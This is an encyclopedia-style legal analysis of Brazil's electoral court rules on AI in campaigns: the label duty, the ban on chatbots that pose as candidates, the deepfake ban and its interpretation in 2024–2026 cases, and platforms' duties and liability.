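# Brazil's election rules on AI and deepfakes (TSE Resolution 23.732/2024)

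## The 2024 resolution, AI labels and campaign chatbots

Brazil's election rules on artificial intelligence are part of the national regulation on electoral propaganda, which covers communication meant to win or cost a candidate votes. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE), the country's highest electoral court, approved them on 27 February 2024 in *Resolução nº 23.732* (the 2024 resolution), which amended Resolution 23.610 of 2019 (the propaganda resolution). Campaigns must label images and sounds that they make with AI. They may not run a chatbot that poses as the candidate or use a deepfake to help or harm a candidacy. The rules also impose duties on online platforms. They first applied to the municipal elections of 6 October 2024, in which more than 150 million voters were to choose mayors and councillors in 5,568 municipalities. *Regulating the use of AI for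 Brazilian elections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group that tracks online disinformation, describes the rules as among the first attempts anywhere to regulate generative AI in an election. In March 2026 the court amended them for that year's general elections.

### Why a court writes campaign rules

In Brazil, the judges who settle election disputes also organise the elections. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser traces this arrangement to the Old Republic (1889–1930), which had a strong reputation for electoral fraud. The reformers of 1930 reasoned that unelected judges were more likely to be impartial than legislators, who had a direct interest in who won. Brazil therefore created a separate electoral judiciary in 1932 to do both jobs.

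The TSE has seven members: three Supreme Court justices, two judges from the Superior Court of Justice, and two lawyers whom the president appoints from lists that the Supreme Court draws up. Nobody serves more than four years. Neisser accepts that this turnover makes the case law less stable. The AI rules are an example, as only two of the seven judges who voted on the 2024 text, Nunes Marques and Floriano de Azevedo Marques, were still on the bench when the court ruled on an unlabelled AI video in August 2026.

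The court's power to write rules comes from statute, chiefly Article 105 of the Elections Law (Law 9,504 of 1997). The court may issue the instructions needed to carry out the law, but it must first hear the parties' representatives at a public hearing. It may not restrict rights or set sanctions that are not in the law. It must publish its resolutions by 5 March of the election year, since later ones do not apply to that year's election. Neisser interprets these limits to mean that a resolution can supply practical detail where a law is too broad, but cannot create a new penalty, crime or unlawful act. He adds that Congress widened the court's authority over digital technology in 2009 because technology tends to change faster than legislation.

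Whether the AI articles stay within those limits is disputed. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, told Courthouse News that it is "quite reasonable" for a resolution to spell out what a statute already provides. But she thought AI in campaigns was different, because there is no clear legal framework for the court to spell out. The Senate has passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, but Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the final vote had been postponed until after the 2026 elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Brazil has held two elections under the court's AI rules without a general AI statute.

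### How the court made the text

Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the TSE, chose Justice Cármen Lúcia as rapporteur, the judge who prepares a text and puts it to the vote. Fake audio clips of likely mayoral candidates were already circulating in WhatsApp groups before the rules passed. DFRLab counted at least three, in which the candidates seemed to insult public servants or opponents.

The court held its public hearing on 25 January 2024. Cármen Lúcia reported that she had adopted 58 suggestions, partly accepted 96 and refused 243. These figures cover the whole revision of the propaganda rules, including those on AI. Some of the refused proposals only repeated what the draft already contained, so the number of refusals slightly overstates the disagreement. She found that others conflicted with the constitution, a statute or case law, or offered no technical improvement.

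One accepted suggestion narrowed the label rule considerably. The draft that went to the hearing, reproduced in the TSE's *Análise de Contribuições*, required a notice on content fabricated or manipulated with any digital technology, including AI. It also tied a breach to Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to produce or sell untrue videos about parties and candidates. A contributor proposed limiting the duty to synthetic multimedia content generated with AI, and the rapporteur agreed. In the final text, the reference to Article 323 moved from the label article to the one on false content and deepfakes. It fits better there, since a video can lack a label without containing anything untrue.

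The court approved the resolution by majority on 27 February. Only Floriano de Azevedo Marques dissented, and only on the purchase of a rival's name as a search keyword, so no judge voted against the AI articles. Cármen Lúcia signed the text on 1 March, four days before the deadline.

### What counts as AI and as synthetic content

The 2024 resolution added entries to Article 37, the glossary of the propaganda resolution, including definitions of artificial intelligence and synthetic content. The glossary defines artificial intelligence as a computer system based on logic, knowledge representation or machine learning that takes input from people or machines and, with varying autonomy, produces synthetic content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must serve objectives set in advance and be capable of influencing virtual or real environments. The definition is broad enough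 to cover old rule-based programs as well as current generative models.

Synthetic content is an image, video, audio recording, text or virtual object that digital technology, including AI, has generated or "significantly modified". This includes a photograph that someone has thoroughly reworked by hand in an image editor without AI.

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, object that the court never explains the word "significantly". They expect disputes over what needs a label and worry that campaigns will use the ambiguity to leave manipulated material unmarked. The objection seems right, but the exemptions in the label article settle some of the most common cases without requiring a judgment about how significant a change was.

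### The label duty

Article 9-B requires a label when electoral propaganda, in any medium, contains synthetic multimedia content generated with AI. The duty applies only if the AI was used to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to change their speed.

When these conditions are met, the duty falls on whoever is responsible for the propaganda. That can include people other than candidates, and Article 3-C extends the label rules to political content outside the campaign period, where they bind the people and entities who create or spread it. DFRLab read the rules more narrowly than they are worded, as covering media that campaigns make themselves but not material from people with no link to a party or candidate. Under the 2026 wording, the propaganda rules do not cover consensual messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups.

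The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must state that the content was fabricated or manipulated and which technology the maker used. It is unclear how specifically the notice must identify the technology. DFRLab interpreted the rule as requiring the name of the tool. However, a 2026 order in the football case below required only clear identification of "AI or synthetic content" before the video could be reposted, which suggests that a general notice may be enough.

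The form of the notice follows the medium:

- In audio, it comes at the start.
- On a still image, it is a label (the text adds "watermark" in brackets) and also forms part of the audio description for blind users.
- A video needs both, so a notice at the start as well as the label and the audio description.
- In print, it goes on every page or face that carries the AI-made content.

Campaigns do not need to label adjustments that improve image or sound quality, graphic elements such as logos, vignettes and visual identity, or customary campaign marketing. The court's example of customary marketing is a montage in which candidates and supporters seem to stand together in a single photograph. Campaigns may use AI for many other purposes if they label it and comply with the bans, so DFRLab is misleading when it presents these exemptions as the three situations in which campaigns may use AI.

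The glossary counts AI-written text as synthetic content, but Article 9-B refers to multimedia and to operations on images or sounds. A candidate can therefore have a model write a speech, a manifesto or a thousand posts without having to tell voters. The rule for print does not change this, because it only sets the form of the notice when the article already requires one.

The restriction to AI has also had practical effects. In São Paulo in 2024, Ricardo Nunes, a candidate for mayor, posted a video that showed a rival, Pablo Marçal, in what looked like a prison cell and, in another scene, wearing a crown. Marçal complained that the video used AI without a label. Leite and Azeredo report that the regional electoral court saw a mere superimposition of images, not a use of AI capable of misleading the voter. Marçal would have had a better case under the draft that went to the January hearing,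 which referred to any digital technology. The judges also referred to AI "capable of misleading" the voter, a condition that Article 9-B does not contain.

### Chatbots and avatars

The rules apply to text when a machine uses it to talk to voters. Paragraph 3 of Article 9-B extends the duty to disclose to chatbots (programs that hold a conversation), avatars (digital figures that speak or act for someone) and other synthetic content that a campaign uses as a go-between with the public. It also prohibits any simulated conversation with the candidate or another real person.

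A campaign may put a bot on its website to answer questions about its health policy if it makes clear to users that the bot is artificial. The bot may not write "I will build this clinic" in the candidate's name. Disclosure does not appear to make this permissible, since the prohibition extends to "any" simulation and has no exception for disclosed ones. A bot can impersonate the candidate without a realistic voice, or through text alone.

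The paragraph protects only real people. It allows a bot with an invented persona, such as a cartoon guide to the party programme, if the campaign discloses it. If the figure speaks or moves on video, the separate deepfake ban may apply, because its text also mentions fictitious persons.

Five ordinary pieces of campaign material come out as follows.

| Material | Result under Article 9-B | Reason |
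|---|---|---|
| Colour correction of a candidate's photograph | No label | It improves image quality |
| Composite photograph of the candidate and an ally | No label | It is a customary campaign montage |
| AI-made background behind the real candidate | Label | AI creates or replaces part of the image, and no exemption clearly fits |
| Question-and-answer bot that discloses what it is | Lawful | It meets the duty to inform and imitates nobody |
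| Bot that speaks as the candidate | Unlawful, with or without disclosure | It simulates a conversation with the candidate |

Two of these exemptions have limits. A background that is only a coloured pattern may count as visual identity and need no label, but an AI-made hospital or crowd surely does need one. A composite photograph of candidates and supporters needs no label, but the exemption presupposes that the supporters are real, and the rest of the resolution still applies. In Pranchita, a town in Paraná, a party posted pictures of an Independence Day parade with its candidates and logos added, so that teachers and others in the photographs seemed to be supporters. The regional court found a breach of Article 9-C, which prohibits manipulated content that spreads untrue or decontextualised facts.

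### What follows from a missing label

A breach of the label or chatbot rule leads to immediate removal of the content or, for a bot, suspension of the communication service. The platform may act on its own initiative or on a court's order, and it can share liability if it fails to act. The 2024 resolution's provision on fines for unlawful content refers to Articles 9 and 9-C but not 9-B, so the usual penalty for a missing label is removal. That fits the limits of Article 105 fairly well. The text still allows an inquiry under the much heavier penalties for deepfakes, which include loss of candidacy or office.

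The TSE applied the rule to an unlabelled video in *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). On 13 June 2026, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy with about 727,000 Instagram followers, posted a video of an invented football match. It showed President Lula's team beating opponents who included a realistic likeness of Flávio Bolsonaro, then a prospective presidential candidate. The caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias. According to the complaint, the video had 30,600 views. Bolsonaro's party, the Liberal Party, asked the court to have the video taken down and automatically blocked wherever it reappeared.

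Justice André Mendonça granted part of the request. He wrote that satire and football metaphors do not justify court intervention, and that harsh criticism of politicians deserves strong protection. He objected to the use of realistic images of real people in a negative electoral message with no visible notice that the scene was artificial. He ordered the post taken down within 24 hours and prohibited Farias from reposting it without a label, with a daily fine for noncompliance. He refused to order automatic blocking, which might have caught legitimate comment and journalism. The full court upheld the order unanimously on 14 August.

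Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wanted a simpler ground. He argued that omitting the label is unlawful whether or not the video could mislead anyone. The wording of Article 9-B better supports his view, since the duty arises from the use of AI and the text does not mention deception. Mendonça also took realism and the risk of confusion into account, which leaves some doubt about how the court would treat an unlabelled cartoon. Azevedo Marques also thought that the video broke the deepfake ban, in which case a label could not have made it lawful. The order treated the matter as one of labelling, since it let Farias repost the video with a notice. About two weeks later the court settled on a narrower definition of a deepfake, as Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reported.

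All this assumes that labels work. Leite and Azeredo doubt it, because people see so many warnings online that many voters may skip this one, as they skip terms of use and cookie notices. They argue from analogy and offer no measurements, so the point is not established. But Mendonça's reasoning gives it some support. He concluded that a label was indispensable because people watch short videos out of context and with little attention, and that inattention is also a reason to think they will miss the label.

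### The additions of 2026

The court repeated this procedure for the October 2026 general elections, with Nunes Marques as rapporteur and a hearing on 4 February. It unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (the 2026 resolution) on 2 March. The resolution made three changes to Article 9-B.

The label duty now covers content generated with AI "or equivalent technology". This moves the rule partway back towards the January 2024 draft, but it is hard to tell how far because the court does not define equivalence. It is unclear whether the duty now covers a manual montage like the one in the São Paulo case.

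Platforms that sell paid boosting, which shows political content to more people for a fee, must now provide a field where advertisers can declare the use of AI. The declaration does not replace the label.

The most severe addition is a blackout from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. During this period, nobody may publish, republish or boost new synthetic content made or altered with AI that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled or the post is unpaid. If polls close at 5 p.m. on a Sunday, the ban runs from 5 p.m. on Thursday to 5 p.m. on Monday. A breach again means immediate removal. Nunes Marques said the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical days. Neisser estimates that the electoral courts can take content down in an hour or two, but a fake that appears on the eve of the vote leaves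 its target almost no time to respond.

The blackout is narrower than the halt to all AI-made campaign material that Courthouse News described. A campaign may still post a labelled video of an imaginary hospital on the Saturday if no candidate or public figure appears in it, and the word "new" suggests that older posts may stay up. But the three exemptions in Article 9-B lift only the duty to label, and the court did not extend them to the blackout. Read literally, the blackout therefore bars a campaign from first posting an AI-made composite photograph of a candidate and an ally two days before the vote, even though the same photograph needs no label in September. A retouched portrait would also be unlawful if the retouching "significantly modified" it.

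## The deepfake ban and what courts count as a deepfake

Article 9-C of the TSE's propaganda resolution contains two bans that apply even if the content is labelled. The opening clause prohibits fabricated or manipulated content in electoral propaganda if it spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. Paragraph 1 prohibits using a deepfake to harm or favour a candidacy, even if the person depicted has authorised it. It defines deepfakes as synthetic audio or video, digitally generated or manipulated, that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

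The opening clause covers content in any format, made with any technique, if it is untrue or out of context and could damage the election. A forged newspaper page announcing that a rival has withdrawn would breach it. The deepfake ban in paragraph 1 has neither condition. If a candidate lost her voice to illness and had a program read her real manifesto in a clone of it, the recording would still seem to break the ban, because it uses a synthetic voice to win votes.

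### Still images and labelled videos

Paragraph 1 does not mention still images, so an AI-made photograph of a mayor taking a bag of cash is not a deepfake under the rules, however real it looks. A campaign that posted it would probably still break the law. The opening clause covers every format, and Article 10, paragraph 1-A, also prohibits using technology to fabricate images that spread false or seriously decontextualised facts about a candidate. Both provisions require a falsehood, so the gap matters most for flattering pictures. A campaign may publish a synthetic photograph of its candidate arm in arm with a singer who really does support her, but animating the same picture for even five seconds would make it a deepfake.

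The ban is also hard to reconcile with the label rule. Article 9-B lets a campaign create or replace images and sounds with AI if it discloses this, while paragraph 1 of Article 9-C forbids it to create or replace a person's image or voice at all. *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* (Coura, Liz and Gomes, 2026), by three members of the Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law (ABRADEP), points out that the two provisions use the same verbs and finds no workable test for telling permitted content from prohibited content. It adds that the ban covers avatars, dubbing and voice clones that candidates use to save money or reach voters with disabilities, with no intention to deceive.

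This is slightly overstated, since paragraph 1 concerns people and Article 9-B concerns images and sounds in general. A labelled AI video of an empty hospital ward is lawful. But the ban extends to fictitious people, so the same video is arguably unlawful if it includes a synthetic nurse, and most campaign videos have people in them. In August 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok e põem em xeque* that videos of AI-generated "voters" declaring their choice for president had reached 7.4 million views on TikTok. On the wording of paragraph 1, a label would not make these videos lawful.

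Coura and colleagues would ban any manipulation that reuses identifiable existing material to simulate a real person, even if that person consents, because consent may be coerced or strategic. Campaigns could still use new content that imitates nobody in particular, such as an invented narrator, if they labelled it. That would allow the synthetic nurse. But judges would have to find out what material the maker started from, and Coura and colleagues say that face-swapped and wholly generated videos now look much the same.

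ABRADEP sent its proposals to the TSE for the February 2026 hearings. The court left Article 9-C unchanged but made breaches easier to prove. Under the new Article 9-I, a judge may shift the burden of proof when the complainant would have excessive difficulty proving digital manipulation. The person who posted the content must then show how and at which stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true.

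### From removal to loss of office

The mildest consequence of a breach is removal of the content. Article 9-H allows a court to add the fine in Article 57-D of the Elections Law, which ranges from R$5,000 to R$30,000. Training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, cite a case in which the TSE restored the maximum fine of R$30,000 over an untrue video on a social network.

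Judges' interpretation of Article 57-D is much of the reason this fine applies to deepfakes. The article protects free expression online and prohibits anonymity, and read plainly, its fine is for anonymous posts. The TSE also applies it to people who post under their own names if they abuse freedom of expression by publishing insults or information they know to be false.

Under paragraph 2 of Article 9-C, a breach of either ban constitutes abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and leads to loss of registration or mandate. The paragraph also requires a criminal inquiry under Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which covers untrue videos and carries two months to a year of detention or a fine.

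The court may not create sanctions of its own, so it is open to question whether a resolution can attach loss of office to this conduct. The best defence of the resolution is that Complementary Law 64 of 1990 already provides for loss of registration or mandate, and eight years of ineligibility, in cases of abuse of power or misuse of the media. On this view, the court merely identified one way of misusing the media.

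Read literally, the word "configures" in paragraph 2 makes every deepfake an abuse, including a silly one with 200 views. But the 1990 law requires judges to weigh how grave the circumstances were before they find an abuse. Paragraph 2 also uses the term "abuse of political power", which Brazilian courts normally keep for officials who exploit their posts, although a challenger with no office can make a deepfake too. The court cites Article 57-J of the Elections Law as a source of its authority, but that article empowers it to regulate internet propaganda under the Elections Law and does not mention the 1990 law on abuse.

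The paragraph is defensible if judges read it as a reference to the 1990 law and still consider how serious the case was. If they read it as imposing an automatic penalty, it looks like a rule only Congress could enact.

### Fortaleza and the "objective" ban

Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seemed to endorse him. AI had altered their speech so that each said a phrase meaning roughly "I'm with Leitão". André Fernandes, a rival candidate, complained that the video was a deepfake and that it used a foreign language, since Brazilian campaign material must be in Portuguese.

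A local judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The regional court of Ceará cancelled the fine because it thought the video could not favour or harm a candidacy, or create "mental states" in voters. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE, deciding alone, restored the fine. Leitão appealed to the full court, which ruled against him unanimously on 8 May 2026 in the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026).

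Leitão's lawyers argued that the video was plainly a joke, with editing too crude to fool anyone. They cited a Supreme Court decision that protects satire, and said the regional courts had come to require that content have an appearance of truth before calling it a deepfake. They also argued that because paragraph 1 belongs to Article 9-C, it should apply only when the conditions in the article's opening clause are met, including potential damage to the election.

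Cueva replied that the deepfake ban is "objective", meaning that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to violate it, and the complainant need not prove that the content could mislead voters. This fits the wording of paragraph 1, which refers to the content's purpose but not its effect. The regional court had considered whether four celebrities could really win votes for Leitão, but under the text it matters only whether he used them to try. Cueva noted the satire argument from the Supreme Court precedent but did not answer it.

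The ruling could not remove Leitão, who had won the election for mayor, because removal from office requires a separate action for abuse. Fernandes had filed a complaint about irregular propaganda, and such a complaint can lead to a fine.

Cueva relied on a 2025 decision in which Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine over a video from São Paulo state that used AI to make Donald Trump appear to support a local candidate. Some voters might believe that a politician like Trump had taken sides in a Brazilian town, while few would believe it of Tom Cruise, but this difference does not matter under the objective reading.

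A case from Paraíba is closer still to ordinary deception. According to TRE-PB, the state's regional court, a candidate reposted a supporter's video in which a well-known presenter seemed to praise her on *Jornal Nacional*, Brazil's main evening news programme. The first judge found a breach of paragraph 1. An objective ban applies equally to this candidate and Leitão, so courts can reflect any difference in seriousness only in the size of the fine.

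### The AI Bolsonaro at the party convention

Four months after the Fortaleza decision, the court took a narrower view of what counts as a deepfake. The case arose from the Liberal Party's national convention on 25 July 2026, where the party nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president. The party played a video message of support from an AI version of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, as Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. The simulated Bolsonaro called his imprisonment arbitrary and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms". The video carried a notice that it was AI, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Bomba no TSE* (2026).

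The federation of President Lula's Workers' Party and two allies asked the TSE to act, arguing that the video was a deepfake and also early campaigning, since propaganda may begin only after 15 August. On 1 September the court refused by four votes to three. Meio News says the rejected request was for urgent relief, while TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) says the judges refused to impose a fine. A refusal of urgent relief would not necessarily have ended the case.

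Nunes Marques, the court's president and the rapporteur, held that the video was not electoral propaganda. He considered the convention a closed event, although it was shown on YouTube, and distinguished support addressed to party members from propaganda addressed to voters (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). He saw no explicit request for votes and did not think that using AI at a convention was in itself an attempt to get around the law. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him.

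The court also adopted general rules for later cases. A deepfake must now be realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording, and it must be intended to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or expression of a person, whether living, dead or fictitious. According to TVT News, the standard is a "high degree" of realism, and the content must come from AI or equivalent technology. The technology requirement narrows the definition further, because paragraph 1 covers anything "digitally" generated or manipulated, which could include a skilled manual edit.

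The court decided by five votes to two that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda. It held by four to three that streaming a convention does not automatically turn an expression of support into early campaigning. Judges must look at its content, language, audience and context.

Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented from the result. According to TVT News, they thought the court should consider the audiovisual manipulation whether or not anyone had asked for votes. Two weeks earlier, in a separate vote on the AI football video, Azevedo Marques had argued that the falsehood lies in making a person say what they never said, even if the message is supposed to help them, because voters should decide based on real events. This reasoning also answers the argument from consent, because Jair Bolsonaro did not speak the words, though he may well have approved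 them.

Aranha voted against the result but did not join Cueva and Azevedo Marques in opposing limiting the ban to electoral propaganda. Presumably she thought the convention video was propaganda.

### How the ruling fits with the earlier decisions and the text

The realism test is hard to reconcile with the Fortaleza decision. In May, Leitão's lawyers argued that a deepfake needs an appearance of truth, and the court unanimously ruled against them. In September, it adopted a very similar definition. A change of judges explains little of this, because although Toffoli had replaced Cármen Lúcia by then, Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira had all joined the May ruling.

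The two decisions can be reconciled by separating realism, which is a quality of the recording, from deception, which depends on what viewers believe. A flawless video of Taylor Swift endorsing a mayor is realistic even if every viewer laughs at it, so the court could still ban it without proof that it might mislead anyone. A clumsy one would now be lawful under paragraph 1. On this reading, Leitão would have had a real chance in September, since his lawyers called the editing crude and the TSE never decided whether it was, because it thought the question irrelevant.

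The ban needed a limit of this kind because without one it covered cartoons, puppets and plainly absurd sketches, and so prohibited a lot of political humour during elections. But judges must now assess how realistic a fake is, and they will disagree. Campaigns can also stay within the rules by making their fakes slightly less realistic. Still, realism is easier to check than what voters believed.

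The limit to electoral propaganda has a weaker basis. The argument for it is that the opening clause of Article 9-C refers to electoral propaganda, and the paragraphs of a Brazilian article normally develop or qualify its opening clause. Leitão made the same structural argument in May, and the court refused to read the opening clause's condition of potential damage into paragraph 1. It is not obvious why the reference to propaganda should apply to that paragraph when the condition of potential damage does not.

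Article 3-C is a bigger obstacle to limiting Article 9-C to propaganda. It applies Article 9-C, "where applicable", to political and electoral content that people publish outside the campaign period. The convention took place three weeks before the campaign opened, and a former president's endorsement of a presidential candidate is political content in any ordinary sense. If Article 9-C applies only to propaganda, Article 3-C adds very little. One could answer that "where applicable" carries over the ban's limits too, so that Article 3-C covers only unlawful early propaganda. That reading is possible, but it gives almost no effect to the broader phrase "political and electoral content", so the dissenters' reading fits the text better.

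Coura and colleagues had complained that Article 3-C gives no objective date on which its duties begin, which leaves room for case-by-case decisions. The September ruling reduces that uncertainty, but by making the pre-campaign period much freer than the article suggests.

It is less clear whether the convention video was propaganda. A contributor to the consultation on the 2026 rules told the TSE that its case law had always treated intra-party propaganda as addressed to the delegates, which supports Nunes Marques. Under the court's own rules, however, an explicit request for votes can be inferred from words with the same meaning as "vote for", and a plea to welcome a candidate with open arms comes fairly close. The 2026 resolution also applies several internet propaganda rules, including Article 57-D, to intra-party propaganda online, so a party event is not exempt from those rules simply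 because its intended audience is the party.

The ruling still leaves campaigns with a risk, because the court said only that streaming an endorsement does not *automatically* make it propaganda. If a campaign posted a thirty-second clip of the convention video in September with the candidate's number, it would be hard to argue that the audience was limited to party members, and the AI Bolsonaro was certainly realistic.

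The judgment was likely to affect far more than one convention. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), published the same day, reported that the pending cases involved simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls, among other content. Mendonça had already proposed criteria for separating deepfakes from other synthetic content in late August, when he ordered the removal of a video linking Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro (Abrão, 2026, *Mendonça manda remover deepfake que associa Flávio a Vorcaro*).

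The court has still acted against attacks on opponents despite the narrower definition. On 22 September, it ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake linking Lula's son to the diversion of social security money or pay a fine, according to Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). On 21 October, Nunes Marques himself suspended posts against Lula's campaign, which had complained of artificial content on 32 profiles, according to Estado de Minas's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026).

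## What platforms must do

A court order deals with one post at a time, but the TSE received more than 15,000 complaints about electoral disinformation in the four months before the 2022 elections, according to *Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (Kira, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025). The 2024 resolution moved part of the work of handling disinformation to the platforms. Article 9-D requires them to take preventive measures, Article 9-E makes them liable for leaving certain content online, and Article 27-A requires platforms that sell political ads to keep a public archive of those ads.

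### Preventing falsehoods about the election

Article 9-D requires platforms that carry political content to adopt and publicise measures against claims that are notoriously untrue or seriously decontextualised and could affect the integrity of the electoral process. These measures include suitable terms of use, reporting channels and improvements to recommendation systems. In each election year, platforms must also assess how their services affect the integrity of the election.

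The platform may not sell paid boosting for such falsehoods. When it detects one, or a user reports one, it must immediately cut off boosting, advertising income and access to the content, and investigate the accounts involved, without waiting for a court order. If it has already boosted a falsehood, a court can order it to boost a correction free of charge, with the same reach.

Article 9-C refers separately to the balance of the contest and the integrity of the electoral process, while Article 9-D mentions only integrity. Article 9-D clearly covers a fake notice that voting has moved to Monday. It probably does not cover a cloned voice that makes a candidate appear to insult teachers, which fits better under the balance of the contest.

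Article 9-D also has no penalty of its own. Kira and colleagues found no court decision that invoked it during the 2024 elections, and no case in which a platform was required to boost a correction. In May 2025 the TSE told them it had found no precedents applying Article 9-D or Article 9-E. Several of these researchers had sat on the court's committee on platforms, so they had no obvious reason to understate its work.

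### One unlabelled video

Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they do not immediately take down certain content and accounts during the election period. The 2024 version covered five categories: anti-democratic acts, serious falsehoods about the electoral process, threats of violence against electoral officials or judicial buildings, hate speech, and manipulated content that breaks the label rules.

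Suppose a campaign posts an unlabeled AI-made video of a flooded, empty hospital ward with a slogan against the mayor, and a voter reports it. Before removing the video under Article 9-B, the platform must decide for itself whether it is electoral propaganda, whether AI made it and whether an exemption applies. The platform may have no reliable way to tell whether the ward is real.

If the platform leaves the video up, the mayor's campaign can ask an electoral judge to order its removal, with a daily fine for noncompliance. The mayor could also sue the platform for compensation under Article 9-E. Because liability is joint, she could claim the full amount from either the platform or the campaign that posted the video. Article 9-E does not specify the administrative penalty, and the TSE is not allowed to create one.

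The campaign itself would normally face only removal of the content. If it had added a realistic clone of the mayor's voice, a court could also fine it under the deepfake ban.

It is unclear when a platform becomes liable. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a note from three Brazilian civil-society groups, ask which event starts the duty of "immediate" removal. It could be publication, the platform's discovery of the content, a user's notice or a court order. On the strictest reading, the platform would be liable for a video nobody had reported, while on the mildest, Article 9-E would add little to earlier law.

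### The repository of decisions

Articles 9-F and 9-G deal with falsehoods that reappear after the TSE has ruled on them. If the full court has ordered the removal of a video claiming that voting machines switch votes, a local judge who finds the same video in a mayoral campaign must follow that decision. The judge must also follow a decision to leave content up. The same applies to edited copies that remain substantially similar. The judge may give the platform less than 24 hours to comply.

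Judges are supposed to find these decisions in a public repository. For each decision, including refusals to remove content, it must contain the full ruling, the address of the content and a description of it. Platforms record their compliance there and, if the court orders it, upload the file, the comments and data about access and engagement. The engagement figures are public, but the file, comments and access data stay confidential.

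According to Boselli and colleagues, the 2024 elections exposed problems with the repository's completeness, clarity and usefulness to the public. They wanted the court to require search tools and immediate updates, but the 2026 resolution left Article 9-G unchanged. An incomplete repository also weakens Article 9-F, because judges cannot easily follow earlier decisions that are missing from it. Even a complete repository would omit many deepfake cases, because it covers falsehoods about the electoral process but not every attack on a candidate.

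### The conflict with the Marco Civil

The main legal objection to Article 9-E is that a federal statute already defined when platforms were liable. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the internet law of 2014, a platform generally had to pay for harm from a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Elections Law has the same rule for campaign material. Costa also argues in *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral brasileira* that Article 9-E conflicts with the Marco Civil.

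CELE's *Judicial Activism or Democratic Safeguard*, an analysis from a Latin American research centre on freedom of expression, also objects that the drafts for the public hearings did not contain Article 9-E, so participants first saw it in the final text. This matters because holding a hearing is one of the conditions on the court's power to make rules.

CELE also expects excessive removal. Platforms have an incentive to remove doubtful material because they risk a lawsuit if they leave up an unlawful post, but little more than an annoyed user if they remove a lawful one. During a campaign, much of that doubtful material will be political criticism. Nobody has shown how often platforms acted on this incentive in 2024. The lack of cases under Article 9-E does not show how often they did, because a platform that quietly deletes a lawful post leaves no court record.

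The court answered by invoking a duty of care. Under Article 9-D, platforms' preventive duties follow from their social function and duty of care, and do not depend on notice from a judge. In her vote, Cármen Lúcia wrote that the constitution establishes these obligations for everyone. This argument is a fairly good defence of reporting channels and risk assessments, but a weaker one of Article 9-E, because Congress had already specified when liability arises, and a general duty does not normally displace a specific statutory rule. Congress had also considered a bill that would have given platforms a duty of care, but shelved it after it nearly reached a vote in 2023.

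The TSE had some support from the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court. In a draft vote on an earlier set of disinformation rules, Fachin (2022), one of its justices, took the preliminary view that the TSE had not exceeded its powers. But he urged deference because a presidential runoff was days away. His vote also concerned the TSE's power to police propaganda, not whether it could hold a company liable for a post that no judge has examined.

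### The Supreme Court ruling of 2025

In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy. As ARTIGO 19 (2025), a freedom-of-expression group that shares its name with the article by coincidence, explains, liability after a notice had been the exception and now became the general rule. The new system depends on the type of content:

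| Content or service | When the platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Most unlawful content and fake accounts | When it fails to act on a notice, without a court order |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | When it disobeys a court order |
| Private messaging and email | When it disobeys a court order |
| Paid ads and artificial distribution networks | Without notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently |
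| Listed serious crimes, such as attacks on democracy | When it systematically fails to prevent or remove them |

The ruling's general rules apply until Congress passes a new law, but they do not override electoral legislation or the TSE's regulations. Kira and colleagues interpret this as protecting the TSE's power to develop rules specific to elections.

That largely answers the objection based on the Marco Civil, but a conflict remains within electoral law. The exception preserves both the Elections Law, which requires a court order before a platform is liable, and the TSE's regulations, which seem to require no such order under Article 9-E. Boselli and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting Article 19 apply equally to the rule in the Elections Law. Their argument seems right, but the Court did not strike down that rule.

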